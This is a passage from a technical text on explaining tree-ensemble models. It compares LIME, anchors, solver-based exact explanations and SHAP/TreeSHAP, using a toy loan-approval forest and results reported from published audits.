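Two anchors can also contradict each other. When few applicants lack both a repaid loan and collateral, "income" can be a valid anchor for approving applicant 111. It then also applies to applicant 100, but so does the anchor "no repaid loan and no collateral", which predicts a rejection. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely and suggest raising the precision threshold if one occurs. Here a threshold of 0.98 would rule out "income", whose precision is 0.97.

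Bins cause problems for anchors, as they do for LIME. The one-test tree from an earlier section outputs 1 for incomes of at least 30,000, but that value falls inside a bin that runs from 27,000 to 41,000. If real incomes are spread evenly across the bin, about 79 percent of the people in it pass the test. For an applicant earning 32,000, the most precise rule available is "income above 27,000", with a precision of 0.89, so no rule reaches 0.95. Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that a rule matching the input exactly is always a valid anchor does not hold when the rule can only name a bin. According to Alibi, the library then returns a rule that misses the threshold. The reader can at least see the low precision printed next to the rule, whereas a LIME chart for the same applicant gives no such warning.

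The error is harder to notice when the tree's threshold is closer to the bin edge. If the tree tested for 28,000 instead, "income above 27,000" would have a precision of 0.96 and pass, although it is wrong for everyone earning between 27,000 and 28,000. In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) criticize anchors for requiring high precision only on average over the rule's range. Their method, Sufficient Rules, requires high precision at every value within the range and needs no bins, because it takes its cut points from a random forest.

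Amoukou and Brunel compared anchors with Sufficient Rules on random forests of 20 trees, using criminal records, health survey data and employee data. On unseen real rows, anchors were right in 92 to 96 percent of the cases they covered, and Sufficient Rules in 95 to 97 percent. Sufficient Rules also covered more cases on all three data sets. On the health data, which had 17 features, about 71 percent of anchors had a single condition, but the longest had 16, compared with seven for the longest Sufficient Rule. Amoukou and Brunel attribute the long anchors to the sampling, which treats features as more independent than they are. The example of the repaid loan shows how this can happen.

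Anchors also varied more between runs. When Amoukou and Brunel added slight noise to an input 50 times, without changing its prediction, they got between 7 and 14 different anchors on average, depending on the data, but fewer than two Sufficient Rules. On the criminal records, they got seven different anchors on average even without noise. Several rules can be equally valid, as for applicant 111, but a reader who sees only one may think its conditions are the only basis for the prediction.

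### Why a relevant feature can be missing from an anchor

The first theoretical analysis of anchors deals with text. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) study an idealized version that examines every possible rule and selects the most precise of the shortest valid ones. The standard software for text also minimizes length instead of maximizing coverage, which is slow to compute. To alter a text, the software gives each word outside the rule a one-half probability of being replaced by a meaningless token.

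Suppose a model rates a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The natural anchor is these two words, and the method finds it when each appears once. If "very" appears m times, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 1/2ᵐ, which is 0.94 for four copies and 0.97 for five. With five copies, "good" alone passes the threshold of 0.95, so the anchor omits "very" even though the model still requires it. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this with the standard software.

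The same thing happened with the example forest when "income" passed with a precision of 0.97. The forest also requires a loan history or collateral, but the altered applicants almost always had one or the other. A condition enters an anchor only if the altered samples violate it often enough to affect the precision, so the model may still use a feature that is missing from the anchor.

The reverse inference, that the model uses every word in an anchor, is safer only in theory. Lopardo and colleagues prove that the idealized method never includes a word that the model ignores, but the actual software sometimes does because it works from estimates and does not examine every rule.

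Lopardo and colleagues show that, for linear text models, the idealized method adds the words with the largest positive influence first, until the precision is high enough. In practice, how closely the anchors match this result depends on how confident the model is. On restaurant reviews, the Jaccard index between the anchor and the most influential words was 0.69 over all positive predictions and 0.82 over those with a probability below 0.75. On film reviews, it was 0.32 and 0.59. When the model is very confident, many different rules are precise enough, and the software picks more or less at random among them. Lopardo and colleagues leave decision trees and tabular data to future work, so we have no formula here for anchors on trees like the one that predicts LIME's weights.

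Checking an anchor against real records can also take a lot of data. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports an earlier finding that the regions in which local explanations are accurate can shrink exponentially as the number of features grows. It applies this to anchors, which it treats as classifiers that give the same answer throughout their region. For example, if nine independent conditions each hold for half of all records, only one record in 512 satisfies them all, so finding 59 matching records would take about 30,000. The anchors software avoids the need for so much data by constructing matching rows, but these rows may not resemble real people.

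### Cost and faster versions

Running the model on altered inputs takes most of the method's time. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) write that a single explanation can take several hours in some settings. To save time, their method stores an intermediate rule while it explains one input. This rule covers many cases but is not yet precise enough. For a similar input, the method replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest feature value of the new input, then continues the normal search from there until the rule reaches the precision threshold.

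The table shows average times per explanation.

| Model and data | Anchors | MAnchors | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, census income | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 54% |
| Boosted trees, census income | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 46% |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32.1 s | 18.9 s | 32% |
| Llama 3 (8B), film reviews | 513 s | 58.7 s | 87% |

The largest gain is for Llama, a language model that takes far longer to run than a tree ensemble. For boosted trees on tabular data, anchors were already so fast that the time saved hardly matters. On Llama, the reused rules were also slightly worse, with an average coverage of 0.09 instead of 0.10 and an average of 5.4 conditions instead of 4.3. Yu and colleagues explain that a stored rule can include conditions that suit the new input poorly, so the search has to add others to compensate.

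They report using a δ of 0.6. Under the definition above, this would require only 40 percent confidence that a rule reaches the threshold, compared with 95 percent in the original paper. At 95 percent, both methods would need more samples and take longer than the table shows.

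## Do LIME's and anchors' explanations hold when a tree ensemble is checked exactly?

The anchors method cannot prove that a rule has no exceptions, however many samples it draws. For a tree ensemble, a program can determine whether a rule has exceptions, because the model is a finite list of tests and outputs. Researchers have used such programs to find explanations without exceptions and to check the explanations that LIME and anchors produce.

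### Turning trees into constraints

The first step is to translate the ensemble into logic. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf becomes an implication: if an input passes these tests, the tree outputs this value. For the three-tree example forest, with t₁, t₂ and t₃ standing for the outputs of the trees, the implications are:

- T1: if A, then t₁ = 1. If not A, then t₁ = 0.
- T2: if A and B, then t₂ = 1. If A but not B, then t₂ = 0. If not A, then t₂ = 0.
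- T3: if B, then t₃ = 1. If C but not B, then t₃ = 1. If neither, then t₃ = 0.

The forest approves an applicant when t₁ + t₂ + t₃ is at least 2. To check a rule for approvals, one adds the rule's conditions and the constraint that the sum is at most 1. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then looks for an input that meets all of them. Any such input is a counterexample, because it satisfies the rule but gets the other class. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rule has no exceptions anywhere in the input space.

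Suppose the rule for applicant 111 is "income" (A). A makes t₁ equal to 1, so a counterexample needs t₂ and t₃ to both be 0. This happens only when the applicant has neither a repaid loan (B) nor collateral (C), so applicant 100 is a counterexample. If the rule is "income and collateral", A makes t₁ equal to 1 and C makes t₃ equal to 1. The sum is then at least 2, so no counterexample exists. The solver deduces both answers without having to try every applicant the rule covers.

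Real ensembles also contain thresholds and leaf scores. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) devised an encoding for XGBoost. Each test, such as "income below 30,000", becomes a yes/no variable, each tree's leaf value becomes a numeric variable, and each class's score is the sum of its trees' values. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the rule but for which the explained class does not have the highest score. Searching for one requires an SMT solver, which combines logic with arithmetic.

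If a forest's trees vote, the only arithmetic it needs is counting. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, therefore use a SAT solver, which handles only yes/no variables and is usually faster than a solver that also handles arithmetic. They split each numerical feature into intervals at every threshold in the forest. Two incomes in the same interval follow the same path in every tree, so the solver only needs the interval.

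### Explanations without exceptions

An *abductive explanation* of an input v with class c is a set S of features such that

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

and no feature can be removed from S without losing this property. Some papers call it a sufficient reason or a prime implicant explanation.

A simple deletion algorithm finds a set of features that fixes the class and from which no feature can be removed. It starts with all the features, which together fix the class, and considers each in turn. It removes the feature if the solver proves that the class stays fixed without it, and keeps the feature if the solver finds a counterexample. One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed is still needed after others are removed.

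For applicant 111, the algorithm might first try dropping income, but it has to keep it because applicant 011 would be a counterexample. It can then drop the repaid loan, because income and collateral are enough. It has to keep collateral, because income alone fails for applicant 100, so the result is "income and collateral". If the algorithm tries dropping collateral before the loan, it ends with "income and repaid loan" instead. Both explanations are correct, but the reader sees only one, as with anchors.

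The order can also affect the explanation's length. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a small forest that recognizes *Cattleya* orchids. For one flower, fragrance and sympodial growth (new shoots growing sideways from the old ones) are enough for a positive answer. Large flowers, one or two leaves and sympodial growth are also enough. None of the three conditions in this second explanation can be dropped, but the first explanation has only two.

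A solver can also find *contrastive explanations*, minimal sets of features that can change the class if they take other values. Applicant 111 has two. One contains only income, and the other contains the repaid loan and collateral. LIME's weights don't show that changing both the loan and collateral can change the class, while changing either alone cannot. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, and algorithms use this fact to list all explanations of both kinds.

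### An audit of LIME and anchors on boosted trees

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their method with a small XGBoost model that sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, and each tree makes a single test. For a pit viper, the model predicts "reptile", and the anchor is: no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins. A toad in the same data set meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. (The paper also prints the third condition as "toothed", which makes no difference because the model never tests for teeth.)

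The published trees show that the model never tests for hair either, so only two of the anchor's four conditions affect its prediction. The exact explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The toad fails the last condition because it has no tail. Working through the leaf scores gives a second exact explanation, in which "venomous" replaces "tail". Exact explanations can also be short. For a bear, "gives milk" is enough, because that leaf's score of 0.36 is higher than any other class can reach.

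For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues used the three data sets from Ribeiro and colleagues' tests of anchors, along with COMPAS scores of criminal defendants and German credit records. They trained XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3 per class and explained the prediction for every distinct row. They classed an explanation as optimistic if it had at least one exception, pessimistic if it had no exceptions but contained a condition that could be dropped, and realistic if it had no exceptions and every condition was necessary.

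Anchors are already rules, but LIME's weights had to be turned into rules before they could be checked. LIME lets the user choose the number of features, so the researchers requested as many as an exact explanation of the same prediction contained. They then checked whether the input's values on those features alone guaranteed the predicted class. The table gives the results in percent.

| Data (distinct rows) | Optimistic: anchors | Optimistic: LIME | Pessimistic: anchors | Pessimistic: LIME | Realistic: anchors | Realistic: LIME |
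|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (5,579) | 80.5 | 61.3 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 17.9 | 30.8 |
| Lending (4,414) | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 97.0 | 75.6 |
| Recidivism (3,696) | 99.4 | 94.1 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS (778) | 84.4 | 71.9 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| German credit (1,000) | 99.7 | 85.3 | 0.2 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the recidivism and German credit data, more than 99 percent of anchors had exceptions. Far fewer did on the lending data, probably because the model there is simple. Exact explanations of its predictions have only 1.4 conditions on average, so there are few conditions for an anchor to omit.

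LIME's rules had exceptions less often than anchors on four of the five data sets, but the comparison was unfair to anchors. LIME was given the length of an exact explanation, while the anchors software set its own length and usually stopped earlier. On the German credit data, exact explanations averaged nine conditions and anchors averaged 2.2. Extra conditions can only remove exceptions, so LIME's lower rates do not show that it selected better features. LIME also does not guarantee that its top features are enough to determine a prediction.

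### Does a single exception matter?

The audit applies a stricter standard to anchors than their formal definition does. The definition, which already appears in an early paper on the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), requires only high precision under a chosen distribution. A rule that is wrong for one input in a million easily meets this requirement, but the audit groups it with a rule that is wrong half the time.

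Looser descriptions of anchors can suggest that they have no exceptions. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) quotes the 2018 paper's statement that changes to the remaining feature values "do not matter". If that were literally true, every anchor would pass the solver's check. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, likewise treats anchors as heuristic approximations of exact explanations. On that view any exception is an error, but the formal definition allows a few.

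In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, anchors for the recidivism data were right for 94.8 percent of the real rows they covered. In the audit, 99.4 percent of anchors for the same data had at least one exception. The two studies trained different models, but both results can be right, because nearly every rule can have exceptions that apply to few real people.

The pit viper's anchor shows how much an anchor's accuracy depends on the inputs it is checked against. The model uses seven features and the anchor fixes two of them, leaving 32 combinations of the other five. The anchor is right for only 3 of these. Many of the other 29 describe creatures that do not exist, such as feathered animals with six legs, but at least one describes a real animal, the toad.

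#### Counting the exceptions

In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues proposed measuring how many exceptions an anchor has, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. Their method uses a model counter, which counts the inputs that satisfy a set of constraints, whereas an ordinary solver only determines whether any exist. The rule's exact precision is the number of inputs that satisfy the rule and get the explained class, divided by the number that satisfy the rule. For "income" in the example forest, it is 3/4.

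Marques-Silva reports a significant likelihood of a wrong prediction under the computed explanations. He gives no figure, so his summary doesn't show how often anchors would fail on tree ensembles. Plain counting also gives every combination of values the same weight, including the feathered animals with six legs. It therefore measures precision, as the defenders of anchors would want, but under a different distribution from the one the anchors software uses.

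#### Leaving out impossible inputs

A second approach keeps the solver but forbids inputs that cannot occur. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, learned such restrictions from data. (This is not the Yu of the MAnchors paper.) For each feature, their program looks for if-then rules that predict its value from the other features and have no exceptions in the training data. In census data, for instance, it can learn that a person whose relationship is "husband" has the status "married". The solver then accepts only counterexamples that obey all these rules.

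In the example forest, "repaid loan" alone is not an exact explanation for applicant 111, because applicant 011 is a counterexample. But if we know that everyone who has repaid a loan has a steady income, applicant 011 is impossible and "repaid loan" is enough. This explanation is shorter, but it no longer shows that the forest requires an income. The researchers therefore also provide an algorithm that lists the background rules an explanation relied on, so that a person can reject any that look doubtful.

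The tests covered LIME, SHAP and anchors on 24 data sets, with numerical features split into four, five or six ranges, which made 62 versions in all. The boosted models had 25 trees of depth 3 per class. The table shows the average percentage of explanations without exceptions.

| Method | All inputs possible | Impossible inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.3 | 60.6 |
| SHAP | 72.9 | 93.8 |
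| Anchors | 13.9 | 73.0 |

The defense of anchors is therefore largely right. Most of the anchors that failed the strict check failed only because of inputs that the background rules exclude. But 27 percent still had an exception.

The figures for LIME and SHAP are not comparable with those for anchors. LIME and SHAP give every feature a weight, and this time the researchers turned the weights into a rule by keeping every feature whose weight had a sign that supported the prediction. Such rules can be long, and longer rules have fewer exceptions. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained unnecessary conditions.

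The background rules may also exclude too much. The program extracted almost 2,000 per data set when it limited them to five feature values each, and the average rule was more than 99 percent accurate on held-out records. But if each of 2,000 rules fails for 0.9 percent of new records, a new record breaks 18 of them on average. The solver then treats some real people as impossible and ignores the exceptions they represent. The rules may also still admit some impossible inputs, so the 73 percent could make anchors look better or worse than they are.

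Marques-Silva concedes that treating all inputs as possible is open to criticism and that the later results are less negative. He still considers anchors and similar methods unlikely to make AI more trustworthy. But which inputs should count depends on how the explanation is used. A loan officer predicting decisions about ordinary applicants needs a rule that is right for nearly all of them, and rare exceptions do little harm. A fraudster can enter any combination of values on a form, so a bank guarding against fraud has reason to care about even unlikely exceptions.

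### Exact explanations of random forests

The audit used boosted trees. For random forests, Izza and Marques-Silva tested their SAT-based explainer on 32 data sets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees of depth 3 to 8 and an accuracy between 76 and 100 percent.

On an ordinary laptop, the explainer averaged less than a second per prediction on all but three data sets. The slowest cases had many classes. On one data set with 64 features and ten classes, the translated forest had about 37,000 variables and 70,000 constraints. The explainer took 2.8 seconds per prediction on average and 14.6 seconds at most, while anchors took 28 seconds on average.

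Across all the data sets in Izza and Marques-Silva's experiment on random forests, the exact explainer was faster than anchors on 8,438 of 8,746 predictions, and anchors took about 14 times as long on average. They compared only speed, so the experiment does not show how many anchors have exceptions. The speed advantage is smaller for boosted trees. Yu and colleagues found that an exact explanation took 80 milliseconds on average, compared with 98 for LIME, 351 for anchors and 6 for SHAP.

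These forests differed from many used in practice. The popular Python library scikit-learn averages the trees' class probabilities, but Izza and Marques-Silva changed its code so that each tree cast one vote, as in Breiman's original method. Encoding an unmodified forest requires arithmetic, because its probabilities must be summed. Izza and Marques-Silva also left out categorical features with more than two values, because the library could not handle them.

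### How hard is the problem?

Checking a rule against one tree is easy. For each leaf with a different class, the program checks whether the tests on the path to that leaf are compatible with the rule. In an ensemble, however, an exception corresponds to a combination of leaves, one from each tree, whose tests are all compatible. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

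Audemard and colleagues prove that checking whether a rule has no exceptions is coNP-complete for random forests. Running the forest on a proposed exception quickly shows whether it is one, but every known method of ruling exceptions out takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding the shortest exact explanation belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe are even harder.

Izza and Marques-Silva's proof for the related problem of recognizing an abductive explanation shows why explaining a forest is hard. They turn any list of n if-then rules into a forest by building one tree per rule, which outputs 1 when its rule applies, and adding n − 1 trees that always output 1. The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so n votes are a majority, and it outputs 1 whenever at least one rule applies. Explaining this forest means finding a minimal set of conditions that guarantees that at least one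 rule applies, which is a known hard problem. A fast method for explaining all forests would therefore also solve that problem quickly.

These results concern the worst case, so they do not conflict with run times below a second. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies whether the problem becomes easier when certain quantities, such as the length of the explanation, are small. It adds hardness results for ensembles, which show that keeping these quantities small does not make the problem easier in general.

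Audemard and colleagues avoid the difficulty by requiring a stricter condition than necessary. Their *majoritary reasons* must fix the output of a majority of the trees, each considered separately. Applicant 111's rule "income and collateral" qualifies because income fixes T1's output and collateral fixes T3's. A program can check the trees one at a time, which makes the deletion algorithm fast, and the resulting rule still has no exceptions.

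The drawback is that a majoritary reason can contain irrelevant conditions. In the orchid example, fragrance and sympodial growth guarantee a positive answer, but every majoritary reason for the same flower has three conditions. Those two conditions alone always produce a majority of yes votes, but not always from the same trees. In the experiments, majoritary reasons were nevertheless slightly shorter on average than the abductive explanations. This is possible because the deletion algorithm does not search for the shortest explanation.

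### Allowing exceptions and widening conditions

Exact methods can also tolerate a few exceptions, as anchors do. A probabilistic explanation is a set of features that keeps the class the same with at least a chosen probability δ when the other features vary. This is very close to an anchor, except that the method uses the model's structure to compute or bound the probability.

Giving up certainty makes the search harder, because adding a true condition can lower a rule's precision. For the previous section's tree, which outputs 1 if two features are both present or both absent, the rule with both conditions has a precision of 1, a rule with only one of them has 0.25, and the empty rule has 0.625. If δ is 0.6, the deletion algorithm keeps both conditions, although the empty rule would also meet that threshold.

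*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) works within this limitation by looking for explanations from which no single feature can be dropped. It does this for tree ensembles, among other models. Exact counting is infeasible for large ensembles, so it uses sampling or an approximate counter. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the counter's estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count, where ε and δ′ are chosen in advance. The resulting guarantee has a small chance of error, much like an anchor's.

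Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding a probabilistic explanation from which no set of features can be dropped is NP-hard for tree ensembles, even under a simpler distribution that counts only the records in a fixed data set. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm in this setting can guarantee a probabilistic explanation whose length is within any fixed multiple of the shortest.

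The same problem is easy for a whole model. Here, a global explanation is a single set of features that, averaged over all the records, keeps the prediction the same with probability at least δ. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so the deletion algorithm works and takes only polynomial time. But the result lists the features that matter in general, and an applicant who wants to know the reasons for one decision needs a local explanation.

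By definition, an abductive explanation fixes a feature at the input's own value, or at most within the interval between two neighbouring thresholds. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (Choi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) allows wider conditions, so that exact rules can cover more inputs. In its example, a tree gives a positive answer when X is between 2 and 6, and also when X is below 2 and Y is at least −7. For an input with X = 3 and Y = 12, the usual explanation is that X is between 2 and 6. Another exact rule is that X is below 6 and Y is at least −7. This rule has one more condition, but it also covers some inputs with X below 2.

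An abductive explanation usually guarantees only the class. In the example forest, "income and collateral" guarantees approval, but the score can be 2/3 or 1. "Income and repaid loan" guarantees both approval and a score of 1. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends logic-based explanations of boosted trees from the predicted class to the model's confidence. That brings them closer to LIME, which explains a score.

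### The price of exactness

LIME and anchors can explain a model that runs on somebody else's server, but a solver needs the trees themselves, including every threshold and leaf value. The encoding must also match how the software combines the trees' outputs. If a forest averages probabilities but the encoding counts votes, the solver proves facts about a slightly different model.

Exact rules are also longer. The table shows average results from the 2019 audit. "Repaired" rules start from the anchor, and the deletion algorithm tries to remove the other features first, to keep as many of the anchor's conditions as the algorithm allows.

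| Data (features) | Conditions: anchor | Conditions: repaired | Conditions: shortest exact rule | Seconds to repair | Seconds for the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (12) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| Lending (9) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Recidivism (15) | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| COMPAS (11) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| German credit (21) | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 8.26 | 63.02 |

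A rule with nine conditions is hard to remember and applies to few other people. For Yu and colleagues' boosted trees, background knowledge reduced the average length of the shortest exact explanation from 5.0 to 2.8 conditions on the adult data and from 6.0 to 4.0 on the recidivism data.

The last two columns show how quickly the computing time can rise. The German credit model had no more trees per class than the others, but finding its shortest explanations took about 40 times as long as for the adult model. Ignatiev and colleagues expect their tool to handle only small and medium-sized models because the problem is computationally hard.

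Checking an existing rule is much faster than finding a new one because it takes a single call to the solver. In the audit, each check took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds on four of the data sets and 1.33 seconds on the German credit data. A bank with access to its own model could therefore keep the short anchor "income" for applicant 111 and print the solver's counterexample beside it. The counterexample is an applicant with a steady income but no repaid loan or collateral, whom the forest rejects.

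## When is it better to use the structure of the trees?

Like solvers, some other methods work directly on an ensemble's trees. They compute feature weights or rules from the paths and leaves, often faster than LIME and anchors and sometimes with no random error. But several of these methods work only on trees, while LIME and anchors work on any model.

### The case for ignoring the trees

Ribeiro and colleagues argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that the method of explanation should not depend on the kind of model. A bank that uses LIME can replace its forest with a neural network and keep the kind of chart its loan officers already know how to read. It can also compare the two models on the same applicant. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) compared a logistic regression with CatBoost,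 a program for boosted trees, in this way. For one person in the census data, LIME's six-feature explanations of the two models differed in one feature. For a German credit applicant, LIME listed different features for the two models, although both predicted the right class.

A model-agnostic method can also explain a prediction using features that the model doesn't take as input. For example, LIME can attribute a prediction to words even when the classifier's inputs are numbers computed from those words. A method that uses the structure of the trees can only attribute the prediction to the numbers.

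The same applies when the trees are one part of a longer process. Suppose a bank fills in missing incomes, runs its forest, and then refuses anyone under 21. An explanation of the forest would give a 20-year-old the wrong reasons for a refusal. LIME and anchors can treat all three steps as one model and explain the final decision. They can also explain a model that runs on someone else's server and returns predictions but not its trees.

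Ribeiro and colleagues concede that some fields may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons. If the ensemble is the whole system and the bank owns it, most of the arguments above are weak. Ignoring the trees still introduces sampling noise, hides thresholds inside bins, and requires thousands of runs of the model for each explanation.

### Dividing a score among the features

The main alternative to LIME for feature weights is SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's joint winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for this input and its average score.

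For a set S of features, let v(S) be the average score when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The formula amounts to fixing the features one at a time, noting how much each changes the average score, and averaging over all possible orders.

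In the three-tree example forest, with all eight kinds of applicant equally likely, the average score is 1/2 and applicant 111 scores 1. Three features can come in six orders. Fixing collateral raises the average score by 1/12 in the three orders where it comes before the repaid loan. In the other three it adds nothing, because an applicant with a repaid loan doesn't need collateral. Collateral's Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 1/24. The same calculation gives 7/24 for income and 4/24 for the repaid loan, and the three values add up to 1/2, the gap between the applicant's score and the average.

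LIME's weights for the same applicant are different because they answer other questions.

| Applicant 111 | Income | Repaid loan | Collateral | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, no kernel | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | Average score with the feature minus average score without it |
| LIME, width towards 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | Fall in this applicant's score if only this feature changes |
| Shapley value | 7/24 | 4/24 | 1/24 | The feature's share of the gap between this score and the average |

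Much of the difference between the first and last rows comes from scale. Half of all applicants have an income, so the average score includes half of income's effect. Halving LIME's weights gives 6/24, 4/24 and 2/24, which also add up to 1/2. The remaining difference comes from features that work together or replace each other.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows how to separate these effects with SHAP interaction values. For applicant 111, the interaction between income and the repaid loan contributes 1/12, because the second tree requires both. The interaction between the loan and collateral contributes −1/12, because each makes the other unnecessary. The values left for the single features are exactly half of LIME's weights. LIME and plain Shapley values both merge the loan's two roles into one number, while the interaction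 values show them separately.

For applicant 100, whom the forest rejects, the Shapley values are 5/24 for having an income, −6/24 for having no repaid loan and −3/24 for having no collateral. They rank the lack of a repaid loan first, whereas LIME at its default width ranks the income first. The Shapley values add up to the exact difference between the forest's score of 1/3 and the average of 1/2, while LIME's surrogate does not have to match the score. However, Shapley values are no better than LIME's weights as advice, since the −3/24 does not show that collateral alone would be enough for approval.

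### From KernelSHAP to TreeSHAP

With 30 features there are about a billion sets S, too many to try. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) therefore proposed KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a regression much like LIME's. It chooses sets of features to keep, fills in the other features from a background sample of real rows, and runs the model. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from which features were kept, coded as 1 for kept features and 0 for the rest.

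The main change is in the weights. If s of the d features are kept, KernelSHAP gives the set the weight

π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of size s. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, so the formula has to match the average score when no features are kept and the input's own score when all are. With ten features, a set of one or of nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more features change. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting the formula to all possible sets gives the exact Shapley values. In practice KernelSHAP samples the sets, so its results contain random error, as LIME's do.

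Garreau and von Luxburg also point out that KernelSHAP, unlike LIME, does not use bins. For the earlier tree that tests only whether income is at least 30,000, LIME gave income the same weight for a rejected applicant earning 29,900 and an approved one earning 30,100. If incomes are spread evenly within each quartile, about 45 percent of applicants pass the test, so the Shapley value of income is −0.45 for the first applicant and 0.55 for the second. KernelSHAP therefore avoids this fault of LIME's without access to the trees.

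Access to the trees does remove the random error and most of the computing time. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced, computes the values from the paths. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the program can take one tree at a time. For applicant 111:

| | Income | Repaid loan | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (income) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 (income and repaid loan) | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
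| T3 (repaid loan or collateral) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Average of the three | 7/24 | 4/24 | 1/24 |

The slow way to compute Shapley values for a tree is to pass the input down once for every set S of features. At a test on a feature in S, the input follows the branch that matches its value. At any other test it follows both branches, and the program weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. TreeSHAP sends all the sets down together. At each branch it records what proportion of the sets of each size arrive there, which is enough to compute every feature's Shapley value at the leaves.

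The running time is O(TLD²) for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, so it no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. For a hundred trees of depth six, TLD² is about 230,000. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

Using the structure of the trees helps most when someone wants to explain a whole data set. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated how long sampling would take to do this for a model of kidney disease with 333 features. Precise estimates would have taken almost two days of processor time, and interaction values more than three years. For a single prediction, sampling is often fast enough.

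Reading the trees doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, though. Saabas's older method follows the input's path and credits each change in the average output to the feature just tested. In T2, the average output is 1/4 at the top, 1/2 after the income test and 1 after the loan test. Income gets 1/4 and the loan gets 1/2, although the output depends equally on both. If the tree tested the loan first, income would get 1/2 and the loan would get 1/4.

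### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

TreeSHAP's values are exact only for a particular definition of v(S), and the software offers two definitions. The *path-dependent* version uses the shares of training examples at each branch, as described above. The *interventional* version fills in absent features with values from background rows, as KernelSHAP does.

The path-dependent version has a fault similar to that of Saabas's method. Suppose that 40 percent of the training applicants have both an income and a repaid loan, 40 percent have neither, 10 percent have only an income, and 10 percent have only a repaid loan. T2 can test either feature first without changing any prediction. If it tests income first, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives an applicant with both features 0.45 for income and 0.15 for the loan. If it tests the loan first, the two numbers swap. The interventional version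 gives 0.30 to each in both cases. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes two similar trees that compute the same function but get different feature rankings over a sizeable part of the data. A model-agnostic method has an advantage here because it can't be affected by a difference that never changes the output.

The interventional version takes O(TLR) time for R background rows, and the SHAP documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 rows. Filom and colleagues report that this version is now SHAP's default, but *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes the path-dependent version as the most widely used because it is efficient. Faster algorithms have made it less necessary to choose between the two. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) cites one, PLTreeShap, that processes the background rows once and reuses the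 result, so explaining n customers with m background rows takes time proportional to m + n instead of m · n.

Neither version solves the problem of impossible applicants. Interventional TreeSHAP combines the applicant's values with those of other people, so it too can generate someone with a repaid loan and no income and include the forest's arbitrary score for that person. One could instead average only over real people who share the applicant's values on S. That average is hard to estimate, and it can give credit to a feature the forest never uses if the feature is correlated with one it does use. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

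Users who compare the charts should also check the units. For a boosted classifier, TreeSHAP normally divides the sum of the leaf scores among the features, while LIME explains the probability computed from that sum.

### Rules and neighbourhoods taken from a forest

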